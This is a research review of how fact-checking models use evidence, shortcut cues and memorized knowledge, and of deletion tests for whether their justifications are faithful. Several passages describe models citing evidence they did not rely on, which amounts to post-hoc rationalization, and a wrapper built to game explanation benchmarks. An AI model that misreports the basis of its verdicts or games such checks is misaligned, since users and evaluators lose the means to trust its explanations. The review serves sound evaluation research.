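Wording cues haven't disappeared from the datasets either. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in ClimateCheck's claims, and it scored 60.2% without any evidence. That beat Llama 70B with search results (34.5%) and the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition (39.7% and 37.0%). On AVeriTeC, the same classifier scored 55.2%, less than the roughly 60% it would get by always answering "refuted".

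The comparison with a constant answer matters for language models too. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) gave Qwen3-14B true and false AVeriTeC claims without evidence. It scored 71.0%, against 67.9% for always answering "refuted". This small advantage vanished when they masked the names in the claims, which suggests that it came from the model's memory and not from the claims' wording.

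Lu and Setiawan also looked for leaks in AVeriTeC, whose creators had tried to prevent them. They found that 18.8% of the evidence with a reliable publication date was newer than the claim. Allowing such evidence raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute 3.1 points of this gain to hindsight and the rest to the date filter, which left many claims with little evidence. The effect was negligible on another dataset, QuanTemp++, where only about 4% of the evidence was newer than the claim.

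Leaks are hard to remove completely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses fact-checking articles as evidence, after a language model has deleted every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. This prevents a verifier from copying the label. But a journalist selected the remaining material after investigating the claim, so much of it is probably still leaked by Glockner and colleagues' definition.

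Language models can also check only part of a claim against the evidence. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a model checks whether the evidence supports the most prominent condition in the claim and ignores the rest. On the three existing benchmarks it examined, the shortcut works as well on false claims as checking every condition, so we can't tell from the usual scores which method a model uses.

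In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model that reached 96% accuracy on FEVER. When they removed the sentences it had cited, the model kept about nine-tenths of that accuracy.

### How a shortcut gets a sound justification

As in the unemployment example, a verifier could refute the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers only because it contains the words "did not", and a separate text generator could still write a sound justification from the sentence about his 13 seasons with the team. Given the invented sentence about the Giants instead, the same verifier would still answer "refuted", and the generator would have to contradict the verdict or make up a reason, which would give readers a chance to notice the problem. Ordinary datasets contain few such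 cases, because a cue is only useful to learn if it usually points to the same verdict as the evidence. The more reliable the cue, the more often the generator will find good evidence for a verdict that didn't depend on that evidence.

By contrast, a verifier that reads leaked evidence calling the Google Earth story a hoax, and answers "refuted", has used the evidence. "Refuted, because Truth or Fiction calls it a hoax" would be a faithful explanation, though it wouldn't help check a new claim. A justification that argued instead from the details of the satellite image could be sound and still be unfaithful.

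### Could have used a shortcut, or did?

A claim-only classifier is usually a separate model from the verifier. Its accuracy shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a verifier with access to the evidence uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model trained on such a dataset to a person learning a task from flawed examples. The person has to rely on the flaws if the relevant information is hidden, but may learn the task properly when given all the information.

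They tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model given only the second sentence reached 70% accuracy, and one given both reached 91%. The researchers then took examples that a shortcut could solve and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. For instance, they changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding one through the Sahara, which made "a little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true. The model given both sentences was right on about three-quarters of the 600 rewritten examples, but on only 42% of those where the rewrite changed a sentence from possible to true.

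*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and data. Fact-checking looks like one of the worse cases, given how poorly BERT did on the symmetric version of FEVER.

Hansen and colleagues' results show that a baseline can be misleading about what a particular verifier uses. The evidence alone was the best predictor on PolitiFact, but when BERT had both the claim and the evidence, its score barely changed as the researchers removed the search results one by one. BERT made little use of the evidence, even though it contained the strongest shortcut in the dataset.

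A score on the symmetric set is an average over hundreds of claims, so a verifier that gets only 58% of them right may still have based its verdict on the sentence about the Lakers. Finding out would require a counterfactual test on that particular claim.

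## When does a language model's memory override the evidence it was given?

If a verifier's parametric knowledge and the evidence both support "refuted", the verdict doesn't show which of them produced it. Researchers therefore make the two disagree by asking the model for an answer without evidence, then asking again with evidence that contradicts its answer. If the answer stays the same, it may come from a stored fact or from a shortcut learned from a dataset.

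### Replacing Germany with Taiwan

Many later studies adapt a method from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, they asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War and gave it a passage saying that the US declared war on Germany in April 1917. They then replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again, and the model still answered "Germany".

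The model was T5, a Google language model that they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. They kept only the questions it had answered correctly with the original passage, and sorted its new answers into original (Germany), substitute (Taiwan) and other. Their memorization ratio leaves out the "other" answers:

M_R = original / (original + substitute)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and some other answer 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. T5's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there, so it probably memorized most of the answers that overrode the passages during that training. The ratio also grew with model size, rising on the training questions from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

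Adding passages with swapped names to the training data nearly removed the effect, cutting the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy with ordinary passages rose by 7 points on the questions with unfamiliar answers but fell by 6 points on the training questions.

### PAVE: sorting verdicts by confidence and correctness

Longpre and colleagues were testing whether a model relies on the passage it is given, so they counted "Taiwan" as the right answer. But a fact-checker needs to reach the right verdict even when the passage is false. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) instead score verdicts against the truth, using a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation).

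PAVE first asks a model for its verdict on a claim ten times without evidence. If all ten verdicts agree, the claim counts as "known", which here means only that the model is consistent. Combining this with whether the verdict is correct gives four states:

| Verdicts without evidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | Known-Knows | Known-Unknows |
| Mixed | Unknown-Knows | Unknown-Unknows |

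The model then judges the claim again with evidence. If its first verdict was wrong, it gets correct evidence, and the correction rate (CR) is the share of these verdicts that become right. If its first verdict was right, it gets misleading evidence that GPT-4o has fabricated, either by swapping names and dates or by writing a new passage with the opposite message. The persistence rate (PR) is the share of these verdicts that stay right. The two rates combine into a margin:

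Margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1

A positive margin means that correct evidence fixes wrong verdicts more often than misleading evidence overturns right ones. The margin doesn't measure how much a model relies on evidence, because it is 0 both for a model that ignores all evidence (CR of 0, PR of 1) and for one that believes all evidence (CR of 1, PR of 0).

The margins that Sun and colleagues report don't quite follow this formula. For Deepseek-v3, the calculation is:

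- Known claims: 0.4075 + 0.7170 − 1 = 0.1245
- Unknown claims: 0.6699 + 0.4405 − 1 = 0.1104
- Sum: 0.2349, reported as +0.235

The reported figure adds two margins, so it ranges from −2 to 2. It gives both groups equal weight, although only 7% of Deepseek-v3's claims were unknown. Applying the formula once to all the model's claims gives about +0.14. The last column of the table lists this overall figure for each model.

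| Model | PR, known claims | CR, known claims | Reported margin | Margin over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-v3 | 72% | 41% | +0.235 | +0.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 56% | 44% | +0.085 | +0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | −0.004 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | −0.115 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% | −0.190 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | −0.521 | −0.33 |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% | −0.661 | −0.36 |

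Deepseek-v3 did best, but it accepted correct evidence in only 41% of the cases where its first verdicts had been consistently wrong, compared with 67% where they had been mixed. All seven models are now old. Size seems to help, since Llama3-70B had a margin of 0.50.

Models that judged claims accurately without evidence could still be misled by false or misleading evidence. Given only the claim, Qwen3-32B was right on 88% of claims and Deepseek-v3 on 64%. After each model read misleading evidence on the claims it had judged correctly, it was still right on only about 45% of the full set.

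### How far to trust the PAVE figures

Llama3-8B changed 70% of its consistent, correct verdicts when the evidence was false, but only 31% of its consistent, wrong verdicts when the evidence was true. If memory simply overrode evidence, both percentages would be low. "Stubborn", the term Sun and colleagues use for models with low margins, is therefore a poor description of Llama3-8B.

Part of the reason may be that the false evidence was more convincing. GPT-4o wrote it to contradict the right verdict, while the correct evidence came from existing fact-checking datasets and is sometimes barely relevant. One claim is that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The "correct" evidence against it is that nearly five years had passed since Romney signed the law and that many saw it as a blueprint for federal legislation. A careful reader wouldn't reject the claim on that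 basis, so some failures to correct a verdict may be reasonable. The instructions also told the models to use the evidence together with their internal knowledge, so relying on memory didn't violate them.

A second part of PAVE uses recent events from Wikipedia, which the models should not have seen in training. Every claim in this part is true, and the researchers kept only claims that the models had got wrong without evidence. A model that answered "support" whenever it saw a document would therefore score 100%, so Llama3-8B's higher correction rate on known claims here (95%) may not reflect a real improvement.

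The results also vary a lot between datasets. On 3,000 health claims, Llama3-8B's margin was −0.007, almost the same as Phi-4's.

The paper gives more than one size for its dataset. The introduction mentions over 7,000 claims, but a later description gives 10,866 for the part with fabricated evidence and 3,995 for the part with recent events, or 14,861 in total. Some models may have judged far fewer. Gemini's shares of the four states are 50.00%, 10.00%, 19.17% and 20.83%, which exactly match 60, 12, 23 and 25 claims out of 120.

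### Do artificial conflicts exaggerate the problem?

Evidence fabricated to contradict a model may differ from what a search engine returns. To find out, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built the DRUID dataset in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with 5,490 pieces of evidence, mostly found through Google and Bing. Annotators marked whether each piece supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and they marked about half as insufficient.

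The study compared DRUID with two artificial datasets. CounterFact contains false statements such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC", with evidence that either repeats the statement or corrects it. ConflictQA pairs a model's own answer with one passage that supports it and another that contradicts it.

According to the paper's main text, supporting evidence contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's initial verdict in 58% of cases in DRUID, compared with 97% in CounterFact. For refuting evidence in DRUID, the rate was 7%, a figure given only in the appendix. DRUID has more refuting than supporting evidence, so the combined rate is 24% (653 of 2,669). The combined rate in each artificial dataset is 50%, because every claim comes with one supporting and one refuting piece of evidence. Real searches therefore did produce fewer conflicts than the artificial datasets.

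The gap between 58% and 7% also raises doubts about how much of this was memory. Without evidence, Llama called most of the claims false, including 528 of the 909 that the evidence supported. Llama may have based some of those verdicts on stored facts, but a habit of answering "false" would produce the same pattern. After reading the supporting evidence, Llama answered "false" in only 124 of the 909 cases. It therefore changed its verdict in at least 404 of the 528 conflicts, though often to "none", its option for uncertain cases, rather than "true".

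To measure smaller shifts, Hagström and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to "true", "false" and "none" before and after it reads the evidence. They divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction, then add the three results, counting changes towards the evidence as positive and changes away from it as negative. One claim is that coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes show whether the ingredients are safe, but according to the evidence no such code exists. For Llama, the probability of "false" rose from 0.64 to 0.76 and that of "true" fell from 0.14 to 0.02, which gives a score of 1.16. For Pythia, an older model, the probability of "true" rose from 0.42 to 0.60, and its score was −0.75. The researchers call movement away from the evidence "context-repulsion". They found that it was rare in DRUID but common for refuting evidence in the artificial datasets.

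Whether models use real evidence more or less than artificial evidence depends on the prompt:

| Average score | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Pythia, three examples in the prompt | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Pythia, no examples | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Llama used DRUID's evidence the most of any dataset when the prompt included examples, but the least when it didn't. The researchers had also tested about 21 prompts on 390 DRUID samples and kept those that made the models use the evidence most, which probably favoured DRUID in the comparison. The study makes a good case that artificial datasets overstate how often memory and evidence conflict, but not that they overstate how often memory overrides the evidence when the two do conflict.

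### Why studies disagree about which side wins

Longpre and colleagues found that models often kept their stored answers. In a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, models instead followed a lone contradicting passage about 96% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). One difference is the quality of the passages. Replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" leaves a text whose other details still point to Germany, whereas Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also attributes Xie and colleagues' result to the coherence of the evidence.

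It also matters whether the model has already given an answer. Jeripity Venkata gave five models single sentences that contradicted facts about films, books and similar subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98% of the time. The rates fell to 85% and 84% when the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the sentence was presented as a new source that disagreed. In this second setup, all five models kept their answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. A fact-checking system that asks for a first opinion before searching might therefore make its verifier harder to correct.

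Instructions also affect how much a model relies on its memory. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 questions with passages that agreed with its stored answers or contradicted them, either plausibly or implausibly. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. GPT-5.2 could not fully ignore either its own knowledge or the passage when told to. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89% of the time with an agreeing passage, 72% with an implausible one and only 34% with a plausible contradicting one. When told to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones.

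A model usually follows a well-written document on an obscure subject if it sees the document alone and has not yet answered. It is more likely to rely on memory when the fact is famous, the document is implausible or it has already given its answer. Fact-checking is harder to predict because searches often return evidence on both sides, as they did for 451 of DRUID's 1,329 claims. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier findings that models prefer the passage that matches their memory when the evidence conflicts. The verifier could cite that passage accurately even though it favored the passage because of what it remembered.

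### Accuracy can improve while reliance on evidence falls

Suppose a verifier is checking a claim that a city's unemployment rate doubled. The model learned the correct figures in training, and they refute the claim, but a search returns a forged table that supports it. The verifier is right to keep the verdict "refuted", but a justification that cites the table as the reason is unfaithful, because the table supports the opposite verdict. A faithful explanation would have to state that the verifier disregarded the table because it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Readers might find that unsatisfying, since they can't look up the figures in a model's weights.

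In the opposite case, the model should follow the document because its memory is out of date. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that has stored Andy Jassy as the head of Amazon Web Services, while a document names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. Neither memory nor evidence is right in every case, so developers have tried to make systems choose between them.

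Sun and colleagues propose one such system. It prompts the model for a verdict several times with the evidence and several times without, and measures how much the model's probabilities vary each way. If they vary much more with the evidence, the system discards the evidence and returns the verdict based on the claim alone. In one example, the model consistently answered "support" for a claim about the graduation rates of arrested students. Misleading evidence changed all ten verdicts to "refute", but the probabilities varied widely, so the system returned the original verdict, which was correct.

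A justification that credited the evidence would be unfaithful whenever the system chose the verdict it had reached without that evidence. This is easy to fix in this design, because the program records which verdict it used and could print that beside the justification. Training can produce the same behaviour without leaving such a record. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trained a model to keep correct stored answers when the documents are wrong. On questions the model could already answer from memory, this improved accuracy with wrong or mixed documents by an average of about 23% over a standard training method.

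Conflicts like these make the use of memory detectable. In DRUID, Llama's initial verdict matched the evidence in 1,984 of the 2,669 cases where the evidence clearly supported or refuted the claim, so most cases had no conflict that could reveal the use of memory.

### Do explanations admit the use of memory?

None of these studies checks whether a verifier's explanation mentions that the verifier relied on memory. PAVE allows only the answers "support" and "refute" and leaves free-form explanations out of scope.

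The closest work is *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* by Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025). They examined the internal activations of three small open models while the models explained their answers to questions. For each model, they identified two directions in these activations, one associated with stored knowledge and one with the supplied text. At each word of the explanation, they measured the activation's strength along both directions, p for stored knowledge and c for the text, and calculated the share of stored knowledge as p / (p + c).

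The models drew on both stored knowledge and the supplied text while writing, but slightly more on stored knowledge. When the two conflicted, the activations moved towards the supplied text as the model approached its final answer. Explanations with invented content drew much more on stored knowledge than on the supplied text. These measurements describe what influenced the words of an explanation, but Islam and colleagues don't compare them with the explanation's own account of its sources. Internal measurements can also be hard to generalize. *Memory vs. Context?* describes research in which model components that seemed to specialize in memory or context switched roles after a slight change in the conflict.

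A more direct test would be to collect cases where a verifier kept its verdict against the evidence, ask it to explain each verdict, and count how many explanations mention the disagreement. PAVE could supply the cases, but asking for explanations might change some verdicts. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that models rely more on the supplied text when they have to give a rationale, so a verifier that overrides the evidence in a one-word answer may follow it when asked to explain its verdict.

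## Does the verdict change when the cited evidence is removed?

A justification that cites a sentence implies that the sentence mattered to the verdict. A simple check is to delete the sentence and run the verifier again. The usual scores for this test come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the rationale for each label.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

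Let m(x) be the probability that the verifier gives its verdict after reading the full input x, and let r be the rationale. The two scores are:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's probability for its verdict falls when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the rationale is kept. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

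Suppose the justification for the unemployment claim cites one sentence, which gives the rates as 4.1% and 6.0%. The verifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.95 with all the evidence, 0.90 without the cited sentence and 0.93 with that sentence alone.

- Comprehensiveness: 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05
- Sufficiency: 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02

The cited sentence looks sufficient for the verdict but hardly necessary. Another sentence may repeat the same figures, so the verifier can still compare them when the cited sentence is removed. The justification would then be roughly faithful. But the verifier may instead be reacting to the word "doubled" in the claim, which stays in place throughout the test, and the justification would then be unfaithful. The scores are identical in both cases. Running the verifier on the claim alone would help to distinguish them, but neither score includes that run.

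Some explanations rank every word by importance instead of picking out a fixed rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

### Where the verdict should go

A verifier that depends on its evidence should change its verdict to "not enough information" when that evidence is removed. Fact-checking is unusual in having a correct label for this case. In sentiment classification, for example, a film review with all its opinions deleted has no correct label.

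The benchmark's version of FEVER can't show this switch because it keeps only supported and refuted claims. With two labels, a verifier without its evidence must guess. If it guesses at about 0.5, removing even a perfect rationale can lower a probability of 0.95 by only 0.45. With the third label, the same probability could fall almost to zero.

DeYoung and colleagues report these scores for a BERT-based verifier on FEVER:

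| How the words were ranked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.034 | 0.122 |

A gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. LIME, explained below, deletes words and measures how the output changes, which gives it some advantage on a deletion test. Attention weights did no better than chance. In the random row, keeping only a random selection of at most half the words produced an average drop of just 0.122. The verifier could evidently reach the same verdict from little of the text, as one would expect if it had learned the wording cues in FEVER's claims.

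### Asking a model which words mattered

Researchers can ask a language model which words mattered to its verdict. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared such answers with words selected using gradients. For the FEVER claim that the Lincoln–Douglas debates happened in Alton, Illinois, human annotators marked "Alton, on, October, 15" in the evidence, while Mistral-7B named "Lincoln, Douglas, Illinois, debates".

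The researchers masked the chosen words and counted how often the verdict flipped. For each claim, they masked the same number of words as people had marked, so that no method could flip more verdicts just by choosing more words. The table gives the flip rates for 300 FEVER claims, after fine-tuning on 5,000 others.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 5.0% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
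| Words the model named | 7.3% | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| Words with the largest gradients | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Words people marked | 18.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% |
| All words | 23.0% | 19.3% | 29.7% |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that gradients give more faithful rationales than prompting. On Mistral, removing the words chosen by gradients flipped 37 verdicts, compared with 22 for prompting. On Llama-3 the difference was only 37 to 34, though a variant that multiplies each gradient by the input reached 42. Removing the words that people marked flipped more verdicts than either method on all three models, so neither prompting nor gradients found the most influential words.

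The bottom row is the baseline for the others, because a model shown nothing still has to choose between two labels and will often choose the same one as before. A flip rate of 12% is therefore about half of what was achievable for Mistral, and it does not indicate that 88% of the rationales were wrong.

Before fine-tuning, the test hardly worked. Masking every word changed at most 1.7% of the FEVER verdicts, because the models gave most claims the same label whatever they read. Yet masking random words changed about 12% of Mistral's verdicts and 13% of Llama-3's. A few random words are unlikely to matter more than all the words together, so the partly masked text itself probably confused the models. This possibility is also a more general objection to deletion tests.

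### Unnatural inputs

A verifier trained on ordinary prose was not trained on text like "the rate rose from 4.1% to [blank]", so the probability it assigns to its verdict may fall only because the edited text differs from its training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) sharpen this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that, for a given trained model, the deletion certainly causes the fall, since nothing else changed. But people expect the fall to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model had no data on inputs with text deleted. Its response therefore depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. In their simplest example, a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. When the word is replaced with a blank, the model gives an output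 that no training example shaped.

Hase and colleagues get the model used to missing words by training it on a second copy of every example, with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On FEVER, it lowered the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 33.9 to 22.1 (on a scale where 100 is a probability of 1), while their sufficiency stayed close to zero. They take drops like this as evidence that unnatural inputs had been distorting the scores.

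In fact-checking, however, the remedy trains the verifier to give the original verdict when most of the evidence has been removed but the claim is intact. This rewards guessing from the claim, which a removal test should detect, and could account for some of the fall in comprehensiveness.

Deleting whole sentences or documents avoids much of the problem. A passage with one sentence missing is usually still ordinary prose, and a verifier that uses a search engine often lacks some of the relevant text anyway.

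### Removing evidence in many combinations

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, work at this level. They keep the claim fixed and treat each sentence, table cell or question-answer pair as one piece of evidence. They then run the verifier on many different subsets of the pieces and estimate what each piece contributes:

prediction ≈ sum of the pieces' contributions + baseline

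LIME and SHAP are two standard methods for estimating how much each piece of evidence affects the verifier's output. LIME removes pieces at random and fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs, with one weight per piece. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change a piece makes to the output across every possible order of adding the pieces.

Two invented cases show what the extra runs can add. In both, the evidence is the cited sentence and one other. In the case on the left, the other sentence repeats the unemployment figures. In the case on the right, it is about something else, and the verifier relies on the word "doubled".

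| Probability of "refuted" | Duplicate evidence | Wording cue |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cited sentence only | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Other sentence only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No evidence | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are 0.05 and 0.02 in both columns. For the Shapley value, one averages the effect of adding the cited sentence first and adding it second:

- Duplicate evidence: ½ × [(0.93 − 0.50) + (0.95 − 0.90)] = 0.24
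- Wording cue: ½ × [(0.93 − 0.89) + (0.95 − 0.90)] = 0.045

With duplicate evidence, the two sentences share the credit (0.24 and 0.21) and the baseline is 0.50. With the wording cue, the baseline gets almost all the credit, at 0.89. Bussotti and colleagues warn that the baseline also includes any tendency to give the same answer regardless of the claim, so a high baseline doesn't prove that the claim's wording is responsible.

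They studied five verifiers on four datasets, but ran LIME and SHAP on only three of the verifiers: RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), GFCE (trained to choose its evidence and its verdict together) and Llama 3.1 70B. Each explanation requires running the verifier hundreds of times, which was impractical for GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even for Llama, they cut the number of runs from 500 to 100 and treat those results as rough.

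On AVeriTeC, the baseline dominated the verdicts of both RoBERTa and GFCE for every label, so a justification citing particular evidence for those verdicts would have been largely unfaithful. On the two-label version of FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables, RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts depended mostly on relevant evidence. For its "supported" verdicts, only the baseline was typically well above zero. RoBERTa may have been answering "supported" whenever it found nothing against the claim. Llama seemed to rely more on the evidence and to use more pieces of it.

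For RoBERTa and GFCE on AVeriTeC, a single piece of evidence often pushed the verifier strongly towards "not enough information", even though that label is meant for claims without sufficient evidence. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few claims with that label.

The study also scores the explanations by whether they separate useful evidence from distractors that the researchers had added. LIME and SHAP beat GFCE's built-in explanations in 13 of 15 comparisons. But people decided which evidence counts as useful, so an accurate explanation would score lower if the verifier had relied on a distractor. Claude, when asked to list the useful evidence, had the highest overall accuracy on most of the datasets, mainly because it was best at recognizing distractors. Bussotti and colleagues note that this doesn't establish what Claude based its verdicts on.

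### Training for a better score

One can raise the scores without changing the verifier by searching for a high-scoring rationale. Hase and colleagues start from random selections of words, make small changes and keep those that improve the score, using about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. On FEVER, for verifiers with ordinary training, this search reached a comprehensiveness of 37.7, compared with 33.9 for LIME.

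Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, change the verifier instead. Their BERT model scores each evidence sentence and gives a verdict. During training, it samples a set of sentences as its rationale and makes two more predictions, one from the chosen sentences and one from the rest. It then receives a reward:

reward = verdicts kept with the chosen sentences − verdicts kept with the rest − a penalty for choosing too many or too few

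This formula combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and it measures both by verdicts rather than probabilities. The model had already learned from human-marked rationales, and the table shows what the reward added on FEVER.

| Share of verdicts that stay the same | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen sentences remain | 85.1% | 97.4% |
| Only the other sentences remain | 85.1% | 83.6% |

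After the extra training, the chosen sentences were almost always sufficient for the verdict but barely more necessary than before. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that FEVER's documents often contain several sufficient sentences, and that the model may also have learned spurious cues. Given only the claim, the model got 75.7% of verdicts right before the extra training and 73.9% after it.

One example is the claim that the actress Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. Without the reward, the model cited a sentence giving her date of birth and profession. With the reward, it cited a sentence naming her role in the film, which is a much better justification. However, the model answered "refuted" with a probability of 0.99 in both cases, and the claim contains "did not", one of FEVER's wording cues for "refuted". The reward may have improved how the model reached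 its verdict, or it may have improved only the citation.

### Gaming the scores

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how far the scores can rise without the explanations improving. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

They wrap an existing verifier in a second model, which learns to classify a text as an original input, a rationale on its own or an input with its rationale cut out. These are easy to tell apart because the last two are full of gaps. The wrapper passes original inputs to the verifier as usual. It assigns the verdict a probability of 1 when given only the rationale and 0 when the rationale is missing. In the unemployment example, comprehensiveness would become 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 and sufficiency 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, the best possible values when the verifier gives the verdict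 a probability of 0.95 on the original input.

On FEVER, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.09 to 0.91 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.04 to 0.91. Random highlights with the wrapper therefore scored ten times as high as LIME's highlights without it. The verifier's F1 fell from 90.7 to 90.0 because the wrapper sometimes misclassified an original as one of the cut versions.

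Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to be optimized, and that optimizing for a good one should require real progress. This is their answer to the possible objection that the wrapper reveals little about honest systems, since nobody would build it to explain anything. I think their argument rules out using the scores to rank systems whose developers train for them. It's a much weaker argument against an outsider testing a verifier that nobody has tuned for the scores, because its training wouldn't have rewarded the trick.

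### Deleting a language model's own citations

The removal test suits language models better than it suited two-label BERT models, because language models cite sentences as they give a verdict and can answer "not enough information". Deng and colleagues remove the sentences the model cites, ask again, and repeat this with the newly cited sentences for a fixed number of rounds.

For claims whose correct label is "supported" or "refuted", let a₀ be the model's accuracy at the start and a₁ to a_R its accuracy after each of R rounds. The paper defines three scores, all of which are higher for a model that depends on its evidence:

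- Immediate sensitivity: 1 − a₁/a₀
- End-state retention: 1 − a_R/a₀
- Ideal offset: 1 − the average of a₁ to a_R

Suppose accuracy starts at 0.90 and is 0.63, 0.45 and 0.45 after three successive rounds of removing cited evidence. Immediate sensitivity is 0.30 because accuracy falls by 30% in the first round, and end-state retention is 0.50 because half the original accuracy remains after the last. Ideal offset is 0.49. The researchers' fine-tuned Llama had an immediate sensitivity of only about 0.1, since it kept about nine-tenths of its FEVER accuracy without the sentences it had cited.

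Repeating the deletion helps account for duplicate evidence. A verdict that survives the first round may depend on another good sentence, but the model should cite that sentence next, and it will then be deleted too. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off well above zero. In one example, a Llama model supports a claim about the band Queen and cites the sentence that proves it. After that sentence is deleted, the model still answers "supported" but cites a different sentence that doesn't prove the claim, which makes the second citation a post-hoc rationalization.

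They attribute the persistence to parametric knowledge, and conclude that current models rely more on it than on the evidence. The deletions don't quite show this, because the evidence and the model's memory may each be enough for the verdict, in which case removing one doesn't show which weighed more. Wording cues in FEVER could also sustain a verdict, especially in a model fine-tuned on FEVER. As further support, the researchers compared the neurons that were most active when a Llama model judged claims from evidence with those most active when it judged from memory. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, with some neurons specific to each. This suggests that the two ways of judging differ somewhat inside the model, but it doesn't show which one produced a given verdict.

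A test from November 2026 found more favourable results. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave language models 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with its own evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. When they withheld the claim's own evidence, the models reached a definite verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims. The same was true of a more elaborate procedure in which some models propose quotations and another audits them. Most of the definite verdicts matched the dataset's label, so many of them likely came from the models' memory.

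The two studies leave the model with different text. After Deng and colleagues delete a citation, the rest of the document is still about Queen, and a model can easily treat a related sentence as proof. Passages about somebody else's claim don't create this risk. The datasets also differ, since FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, whose content language models have learned well in training.

A verifier that always answered "not enough information" would pass any removal test, so a verifier's behaviour with the evidence in place matters as much. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore report results both with and without the evidence. With the proper evidence included, a model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged 156 correctly because it declined to decide far more often.

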